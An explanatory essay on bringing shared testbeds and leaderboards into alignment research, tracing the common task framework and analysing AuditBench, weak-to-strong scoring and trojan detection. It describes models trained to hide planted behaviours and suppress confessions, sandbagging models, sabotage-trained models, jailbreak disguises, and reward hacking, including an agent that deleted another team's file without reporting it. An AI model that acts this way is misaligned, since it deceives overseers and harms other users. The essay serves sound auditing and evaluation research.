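# Should alignment research adopt shared testbeds and leaderboards?

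## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to detect when they don't. Much of this research produces methods for training models, supervising them, or searching them for hidden flaws. The proposal is to put these methods into open competition. An organiser would build a suite of tasks with known answers, publish part of the material and keep the rest secret. A referee would run every submitted method on the secret part and post the scores on a leaderboard, a shared ranking of the entries. Entrants could be human teams or automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and submit results with little human direction.

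The easiest example is a contest in alignment auditing, which means investigating a model to find hidden or unintended behaviour. The organiser trains a few dozen models, each with one deliberate flaw, such as flattering users or slipping errors into code. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies of biology, and call its flaw a "planted behaviour". Competitors bring auditing tools, and the referee counts how many planted behaviours each tool finds. AuditBench, a set of such models, already works roughly like this. A contest in training methods would instead start from a model with a known failure, and the winner would be whoever reduced it most. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a small version, in which five AI agents worked in parallel on one failure, read a shared leaderboard and sent their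 trained models to a separate evaluator that kept the test data isolated.

The first argument for shared tests is that groups can't compare their results when each builds its own test. Suppose one laboratory reports that its tool found the flaw in eight models out of ten, and another reports five out of ten. The second tool may still be better if its makers planted subtler flaws or required a more exact description before counting a flaw as found. Developers who write their own tests also know the answers while they tune their methods, and readers can't tell how much that helped. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that the growing number of researchers and research directions could leave the field more fragmented, and calls for shared terminology, studies and computing resources.

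### The common task framework

Speech recognition and machine translation had much the same trouble forty years ago. The remedy that their funders found has since become standard in machine learning, and the computational linguist Mark Liberman gave it the name common task framework. The statistician David Donoho set out its ingredients in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017):

- a public training dataset, in which every observation comes with a list of measurements and a correct label
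- a set of enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from those data a rule that predicts the label
- a scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on a test dataset that the competitors cannot see, and who reports its accuracy objectively and automatically.

Donoho's example is the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest that the film company opened in October 2006. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the details. Netflix published about 100 million of its subscribers' film ratings and withheld about three million, which entrants had to predict. It used half of the withheld ratings to score a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. The split matters because a team that submits repeatedly can gradually fit its rule to quirks of the leaderboard data, and only testing on untouched data will reveal this. Over nearly three years, 5,169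 teams made 44,014 submissions.

Donoho argues that a winning rule is "essentially ready for immediate deployment" because the contest has already tested it, though he notes in a footnote that Netflix never used the algorithm that won its contest.

The framework also needs rules about who publishes what, and when. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the rules used in the American speech and language programmes. The organisers wrote a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, and published it before any work began. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, wrote and published the scoring software. Competitors received training data and a "development test" set, which they could use to score their own systems. NIST withheld a separate evaluation set for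 periodic public tests. When the results came out, participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

An alignment suite would have to replace several of these parts. A listener can label a speech recording by transcribing it, but a model with a hidden flaw has a label only because somebody planted the flaw or withheld a true answer they already had. Submissions would also change, from prediction rules that take little compute to run on a test set to new training methods that may need a whole training run before there is anything to score.

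### From Pierce's attack to hourly testing

The framework grew out of a funding disaster. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs evaluated American research in machine translation. In Donoho's retelling of Liberman's account, Pierce thought that researchers were attracted to glamorous theories of language and paid too little attention to whether their systems translated well. He accused the field of "glamor and deceit". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, traces the charge to the ALPAC report on translation and a piece called *Whither Speech Recognition*.

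Pierce objected mainly to the field's methods. In a passage Liberman quotes, he says the typical engineer built an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". A demonstration could impress a visitor without showing whether one technique beat another or whether the system had improved since the previous year. Pierce's criticism led to severe funding cuts, and Donoho writes that he reduced the American machine translation effort essentially to zero for decades. Funding for speech research lasted somewhat longer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, supported a programme in speech understanding into the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years.

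Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s. He wanted to protect the research from Pierce's accusation by grading it, so he enlisted NIST to create shared speech datasets and judged his programme by how well systems did on them. A 1986 DARPA programme paid for one of the earliest, TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Datasets* records that TIMIT holds about five hours of speech, with 630 speakers each reading ten sentences. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, and an improved release followed in October 1990 with the division into training and test data that is now routine.

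Machine translation research revived in the same way. A team at IBM had obtained the Canadian parliamentary record, which exists in both English and French, and used it to make measurable progress. Donoho writes that by the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the framework for translation too and had hired NIST to produce the secret test data and act as referee.

Neither the sceptics nor the researchers liked the new regime at first. Liberman recalls Pierce's followers objecting that "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." Researchers compared the regime to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. The published scoring code changed their minds. Anyone who had it could alter one part of a system, run the scorer, keep the change if the number improved and try again, and people who had protested at two tests a year began to test themselves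 every hour. Liberman says this method, called hill-climbing, was new to many of them.

Liberman gives two more reasons for the success. Funders could see progress from year to year, so they kept paying. Researchers who worked on the same data with the same metric also formed a community, which many groups joined without funding. According to a 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), DARPA's common tasks began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud", but their most important results may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication among scientists. Barriers to entry matter in alignment too, because a newcomer who wants to test an auditing method must currently find or make suitable flawed models.

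TIMIT is also an early example of what a shared dataset can leave out. Its speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, and the documentation lists 578 of the 630 as white. *Datasets* finds it unsurprising that early speech recognition systems showed large demographic and racial biases. A TIMIT score measured how well a system understood people like those in the recordings, so even hourly testing could not reveal a weakness on kinds of voices absent from the test.

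### What progress looked like

Liberman drew three generalisations from three decades of such programmes. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Progress usually comes from many small improvements, so a gain of 1% is worth celebrating. Shared data play a crucial role, and people reuse them in ways nobody expected. In his 2018 talk, he added that the field had mostly avoided glamour and deceit.

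One way to write the pattern of falling error is

e(t) = a + (e₀ − a)(1 − r)ᵗ

where e₀ is the error rate at the start, a is the floor, r is the yearly rate of improvement and t is the number of years. Take invented but plausible figures: an error rate of 40%, a floor of 5%, and a tenth of the remaining excess removed each year. After ten years the error rate is still about 17%. The curve describes dependable, slow accumulation, and its floor belongs to the test as much as to the methods. Once the best entries reach it, the organiser needs a harder task or better data.

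Donoho goes much further, writing that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. He calls the framework, together with a culture that cares about prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. His many examples include translation, fingerprint recognition and voice recognition on telephones. But this is a correlation, and nobody chose at random which fields would use the framework. Funders could apply it most easily where correct answers were readily available, and those problems may have been the tractable ones anyway. In a history summarised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Liberman and Wayne credit the common task method alongside strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power. Their history supports the view that the common task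 method helped a great deal, but we can't tell from it how much of the progress would have come without shared scoring.

People can act as the referee instead of a computer program. In the machine translation contests that Graham describes for the OECD, the organisers collect online documents that no team has seen, and large numbers of people judge the translations without knowing which system wrote them. This keeps the framework fair but makes it slower, since a team cannot get human judgments every hour. Alignment organisers would face the same trade-off wherever no program can check the answer.

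### Ranking methods and ranking models

Existing AI safety leaderboards are easy to confuse with the proposal. In the first days of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a prominent one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is a public record of how leading AI models behave on safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The published figure for each model is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

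Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

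A company choosing an agent can use these numbers directly, but they are much less useful to an alignment researcher who wants to know how to make agents cheat less. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from different companies and differ in size, training data, training procedure and probably many smaller decisions. The tracker ranks finished products, so it doesn't show which of these differences led to their different results.

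To rank methods, the organiser has to hold everything else fixed. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun kept a leaderboard on his personal website in the 1990s for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Every entry was a learning algorithm tested on the same task. In the February 1999 version that *Datasets* reproduces, a linear classifier misread 12.0% of the test digits and a neural network called LeNet-5 misread 0.95%. When LeNet-5's training included distorted images, it misread 0.8%. Readers could see how much the distorted images helped because the network and the task were the same in both entries.

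The same logic applies to alignment. An auditing contest compares tools by how well they find flaws planted in a set of models. In a comparison of training methods, every competitor starts from the same base model. *Making progress bars for Alignment*, a forum post announcing a weekend event for building alignment tests, offered participants ten versions of one base model, each trained by a different algorithm. If the models differ in nothing else, a benchmark that scores them also compares the training methods. The organisers invited "red teams", participants who play the attacker, to build models that score high on a safety benchmark but demonstrably lack the values it was meant to detect.

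### How the idea reached alignment

By 2022, benchmarks were used throughout most of machine learning but were still rare in AI safety. A forum essay that year argued that building them should be a high priority, and urged people working on AI policy to promote the idea of a race to the top on safety. It argued that good benchmarks would let the field track its progress and move resources to the most productive lines of work, give researchers, especially in China, a professional reason to work on safety, and give regulators something to measure. The essay predicted that too few benchmarks would appear by default, and recommended prizes, workshops and independent institutions to house the work. Some of these aims call for different leaderboards, because regulators need to know which models are safe enough to release, while researchers tracking the field's progress need to know which methods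 work.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, later offered modest funding for benchmark ideas, up to $500,000 in prizes, through a competition called SafeBench. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made a more specific request in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its published research agenda. AISI asks researchers to turn alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks for evaluating solutions.

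Much of the request concerns scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for good behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. One leading approach is debate, in which AI systems argue and point out each other's mistakes before a judge. AISI wants a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with an argument so tangled that an honest opponent cannot efficiently show where it goes wrong. It also wants tests in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions, like a human overseer who cannot follow everything. The test's designers can see all the actions, so they can check the judge's verdict.

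AISI sets an unusual condition on two of the benchmarks it requests, which is that general improvements in models should not raise the scores. One benchmark would consist of problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. The other would measure the quality of research advice, with evidence that scores are uncorrelated with the general progress that comes from more computing power and from training on checkable tasks. The condition addresses a serious weakness of any alignment leaderboard. If every new generation of models raises the scores by itself, the ranking will mostly reflect who had the strongest model, and higher scores will look like progress in alignment even when no alignment method has improved.

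### Crisp and fuzzy research tasks

Research advice is hard to score because competent people disagree about what good advice is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum of tasks from "crisp" to "fuzzy", terms they borrow from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, which means people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

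A fuzzy task can still be easy to score. People find it difficult to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one at once. Tasks are hard to score when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although evidence for it was lacking, until further experiments corrected them.

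Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment involves more fuzzy work than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. A capabilities team trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once deployed, but it cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what happens. It has to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from real outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

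Others see more room for ordinary measurement. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much alignment work is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, even if it is harder to evaluate than tasks where a number goes up. It presents conceptual research as the greater worry, since the main way to check it is for people to think about it. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to dividing tasks into just two kinds, comparing this to "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens".

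A shared testbed makes some kinds of alignment research easier to check, but not others. When checking is expensive, one organiser can pay for flawed models that every group can use. When checking against reality would be dangerous, researchers can safely use a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted flaw, and it is nearly clear-cut whether a tool found that flaw. Somebody must still decide which flaws to plant, what counts as finding one, and whether success on planted flaws predicts success on flaws that arose by accident. Those decisions remain fuzzy however precise the score is. A testbed doesn't help with purely conceptual questions, such as whether an argument about the goals of future systems is sound, because there is no known answer to score against.

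## How does a test with a known answer score an alignment method?

Alignment researchers get known answers in three ways. Some train a flaw into a model and check whether a method finds it. Some take a task that has correct labels, hide the labels from the method, and measure how closely its answers match them. Others pick a well-understood failure, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, collect several benchmarks for it, and measure how far a training method moves a model towards a perfect score.

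### Planting the answer

The forerunner of today's planted-flaw tests was a game for human teams. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. AISI later ran a game in which one side trained models to "sandbag" (perform below their real ability) and the other tried to identify the sandbagging models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues note in *Introspection Adapters* (2026) that ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably.

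Games like these are hard to turn into an ongoing contest because the organiser has to find skilled auditors, and an auditor who has learned the answer can't play again. Another group made the 2025 game repeatable by having AI agents investigate the same model, but results from one model are still weak evidence for ranking tools.

AuditBench (February 2026) widens the test to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made each one by training Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that its output will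 be used as training data.

They plant each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that it behaves normally otherwise. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour, rather than on demonstrations of it. When a system prompt later tells the model that it is PRISM-4, it acts as the documents describe.

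In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the document-trained models at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. To confess here means to state the behaviour in words, not just show it. An auditor could find such flaws by asking, so the researchers added a second round of training to suppress confessions. They used an automated attacker to elicit confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten replies with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. They also trained all the models on more conversations showing the behaviour, so that the models would keep it while learning to hide it. After KTO, confession rates fell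 to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones. The resulting 56 models cover fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

A planted flaw can serve as a known answer only if the model actually has it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 models showed it more strongly than the untrained Llama model. The smaller copies of the suite, built on Qwen3-14B, look less dependable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of those copies against criteria they had fixed in advance and found that only seven clearly showed their behaviour. Their standard may have been stricter than the original one. Still, if a model barely shows its flaw, an auditor who reports nothing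 wrong hasn't obviously made a mistake, but the scorer will count it as one.

Planting can also add flaws that nobody intended. In the first version of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models would finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the KTO models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the repeated experiments, so they differ slightly from those in the March post.

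### Scoring the auditing tools

AuditBench compares tools by giving each one to the same investigator agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent can always chat with the target model, including by writing system prompts and holding long conversations, and the researchers give it one more tool for each test. It works until it has generated 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with a description of the true behaviour. The run succeeds if any guess strongly implies that behaviour, and the instructions rule out vague or general observations. Each tool gets 16 runs on each of 56 models, and its score is the share of those 896 runs that succeed.

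| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all push the model out of its assistant role. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its reply. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, runs them all, and returns the results to the agent. Without this scaffolding, the three tools gave the agent no advantage over chat.

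The model that flatters Anthropic researchers shows why user sampling can work. The agent rarely found this flaw by chatting, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages as a user, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then made the same claim, compared the replies with those given to staff of other laboratories, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

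Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into features that researchers can label by topic. It gave little benefit overall on any type of model, though it did help on one model that is sceptical of AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which had picked out features about AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with scaffolded text completion.

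The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion, the top-scoring tool, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. Since the four groups are equal in size, its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. If the suite had contained twice as many of those models, its overall score would have been about 49%. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of models as well as the quality of the tool, and nobody knows which training method best resembles a flaw that arises by accident.

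The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. The 896 runs are repeats on only 14 behaviours, so a tool that suits two or three of them will rank higher. A lead of 22 points over chat is hard to dismiss, but the gap between 53.2% and 51.6% is too small to predict which tool would do better on a new behaviour.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Scoring a tool by itself would take far fewer resources. Sheshadri and colleagues also did this by collecting each tool's output on a fixed set of prompts and asking a model whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this simpler test failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

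One reason is that the agent doesn't always use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called the tool. Another is that a tool can distract the agent. Petri turns written scenarios into long test conversations and summarises the most worrying ones, but few of the planted behaviours resemble its default scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage and similar high-stakes situations. Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those probes to test ideas taken from Petri. Compared with chat-only agents, they found the flaw more often in the model that defers to users (41 of 64 runs against 17) but less often in the model that withholds information to protect animals (37 against 60).

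The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model has a planted behavior of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its autoencoder features pointed to programming contests and their input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

An auditing score on a leaderboard therefore measures a tool together with the investigator who used it. These results rank the tools as used by Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable agent or a human expert might interpret autoencoder features well enough to change the ranking.

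### Were the tools tuned on the test?

The researchers set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing the tools. These covered six behaviours, each planted in both ways using SFT. The researchers used these models to choose settings such as steering strength and the threshold for discarding incoherent autoencoder features, relying on the tests of tool output instead of full agent runs.

The headline scores include those 12 models. The March post describes its averages as covering all models, and the revised results for two of the development behaviours count all 64 runs, 16 on each of four models. The model sceptical of AI regulation, on which the autoencoder succeeded, is also a development model. A strict version of the common task framework would have left all 12 out of the final scores.

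In this case, the overlap can't account for the winner's lead. Even if scaffolded text completion had found the flaw in every run on the development models, it would still have scored about 46.5% on the other 44. Chat alone must have scored below 45.2% on those 44, since reaching that figure would have required failing every run on the development models, and it found the flaw in some. Tuning also doesn't explain why the autoencoder did badly, since the overlap should have helped the autoencoder too. In a closer contest, though, an overlap of this size could easily change the ranking.

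### Later entrants

Two groups have since used the AuditBench models, and only one produced a score that fits the ranking. Shenoy and colleagues trained an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned from fine-tuning. They planted known behaviours in several hundred other models and used those behaviours as labels to train the adapter to report them. With the adapter, the standard AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. Their comparison seems to use the benchmark's earlier version, so the 59% shouldn't be compared with the revised 58.0%.

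Kane and colleagues used their own test on the seven Qwen models that passed their screening. They fine-tuned each model, and the ordinary Qwen3-14B, on examples of a behaviour related to the planted one, updating only a small part of the trainable weights. The models with the planted behaviour learned the related one more readily, most clearly when 10 to 20% of those weights could change. This is promising evidence for the method, but Kane and colleagues point out that they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Because they scored it in their own way, it is also impossible to tell whether it beats scaffolded text completion. A leaderboard therefore needs a shared scorer as well as a shared set of models.

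### Withholding the answer

An organiser can use a task whose answers people already know and withhold those answers from the method, so nothing has to be planted. The leading example, weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human with a weak model and measured how much a stronger model could learn from the weak model's flawed labels. The test has three steps.

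1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance. The small model now labels a fresh set of examples, with mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance, the only one of the three that depends on the method under test.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

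The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels reaches 80%. A student trained only on the teacher's labels reaches 75%, recovering 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that matched its teacher would get 0, and one that matched the strong model trained on correct labels would get 1. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, simple fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks.

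PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. In an image recognition experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. PGR is also misleading when the weak model beats the ceiling, which can happen if the large model learns the task badly. With a teacher at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 76%, the formula gives the student a 2, above the ceiling's score of 1, even though the student is the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the entries blank.

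Small gaps make PGR sensitive to measurement error well before that point. In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 80%, the same error would change it by 0.5. An organiser therefore needs two models that differ clearly on the task and a test set large enough to measure the difference.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a contest for automated researchers in which the organisers kept the answers secret by removing the labels for both the training and the test data from the computers on which the agents worked. An agent sent its predictions to a remote scorer and got back a PGR. The test set had two parts, one drawn from the same sources as the training data and one from elsewhere. For mathematics, the second part used questions from a well-known American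 competition, and for programming it used harder problems than those in training. The organisers also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not score well by assuming that solutions to hard problems are usually wrong.

Researchers can fit a method to withheld answers even if the method never trains on those answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against the correct labels many times while improving their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end.

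### Combining several benchmarks

A training method meant to reduce deception or sycophancy needs a different kind of score, because it has no hidden fact to discover. The organiser instead knows how a good model should respond. For example, when a user states a false belief in a sycophancy test, the model should stick to the truth. A program can check some responses by matching text, but others need a judge, usually another language model.

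A method scored on a single benchmark may teach the model to pass that benchmark and little else. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner score each method on three to five benchmarks for the same failure. Their jailbreak suite tests whether a model refuses harmful requests disguised by an added string of text, a role-play persona or a rewording. A fix that only recognises added strings would fail on the other two disguises.

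Raw scores on different benchmarks don't mix well, since some start near the top of the scale and others near the bottom. The researchers convert each one into a closed fraction, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The formula has the same form as PGR, but the optimum is always 1, a perfect score on the benchmark, which is a harder target. A method that raises a model from 60% to 75% gains 15 of the 40 points it needed for a perfect score, so its closed fraction is 0.375. The same improvement had a PGR of 0.75 because the ceiling there was 80%, the score a particular strong model achieved with correct labels.

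The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions. To get it, multiply the n fractions together and take the nth root:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

With closed fractions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.08, which is 0.43. The ordinary average would be 0.5. The geometric mean is lower because it penalises uneven results, and it also gives more credit for improving the weakest fraction. Raising that fraction from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the score from 0.43 to 0.49, while raising the strongest from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift it only to 0.45. The ordinary average would rise by the same amount in both cases.

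If one of the fractions is zero, the product is zero and so is the whole score, whatever the method achieved elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also count a benchmark that got worse as zero. This strongly penalizes methods that fix one symptom and ignore another, but it makes the score sensitive to chance when improvements are small. Their benchmarks average about 200 test examples. Suppose a method truly raises accuracy on one of them from 50% to 52.5%. On a random sample of 200, measured accuracy would still be 50% or lower about a quarter of the time, and the method would then score zero even if it had truly improved every benchmark.

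A model can also become safer by becoming less useful, for example by refusing more or saying less. Chen and colleagues therefore add a check on three general abilities: college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualify a method if, on any of the three, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. The tests contain only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals are wide, and a model can lose roughly 11 points before its method is disqualified. With the best methods, instruction-following got worse for all ten failures in the study, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but every one of these methods passed. The researchers write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

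### What the scores leave out

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. The agent's instructions state that a flaw exists, every model has one, and nine wrong guesses out of ten carry no penalty. A real auditor starts without knowing whether there is anything to find, and each false accusation takes time to investigate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small audit that included clean models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. But the design is easy to copy on a larger scale, and Kane and colleagues used a similar one, training a harmless counterpart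 for each of five flawed models.

The scorer also gives no credit for finding a real problem that the organiser didn't plant, such as one of the odd habits Llama had before anyone trained it to be PRISM-4. The planted answer isn't always obvious either. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 planted behaviours but never the goal behind them, which was to please the reward model. A referee could fairly call that a success or a failure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that a tool's success on planted biases depends on how the flawed model was built, so a score on planted flaws is only indirect evidence about natural ones.

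PGR measures how well a student overcomes the mistakes of a weak model, which may differ from the mistakes of people. Burns and colleagues caution that future models will probably be very good at imitating humans, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than today's strong models copy a weak model's. They also caution that today's models have read a great deal of human writing on the tasks in the test, so the right answers may be unusually easy to draw out of them. The training data would contain no such examples of abilities beyond the human level. Computing the ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for the tasks that motivate this research.

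Closed fractions can only cover failures that already have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that a failure may lack one because it is new or was too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that it could still become dangerous in a stronger model. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would often want to do before releasing the model.

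## What has shared scoring done for the fields closest to alignment?

The case for bringing the common task framework into alignment research has six steps:

1. If every group uses the same test, readers can compare their results.
2. A shared test exposes methods that looked good only because their inventors tested them too gently.
3. Ready-made data and scoring software make it cheaper to join the field.
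4. Researchers and funders can see what works and put their effort there.
5. Alignment research mostly lacks these advantages today.
6. Alignment researchers should therefore adopt shared testbeds and leaderboards.

DARPA's speech and translation programmes fit this argument well, but transcribing a recording is very different from finding a hidden flaw in a model. Three other fields are closer to alignment. Trojan detection, the search for malicious behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, is almost the same task as an auditing contest. Adversarial robustness research tries to build models that an attacker cannot fool, and interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers in all three fields have set up common tests since 2020. These tests made results easier to compare and exposed many weak methods, but it is much less clear that they shifted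 effort towards methods that last.

### Comparing results

Robustness researchers study adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misread them. *RoBIC* (2021) repeats the field's cliché that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack on the same model and images. An attack's power depends heavily on its settings, which papers rarely specified.

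*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the settings for everyone. One of its leaderboards uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so the organisers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. Their standard tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. It needs no tuning by hand, so the result depends much less on how hard the tester tried.

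*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the history of TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme that began in 2020. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might read road signs correctly but misread a stop sign that has a certain small patch on it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for the programme. NIST ran the tests and kept the test models on its own computers.

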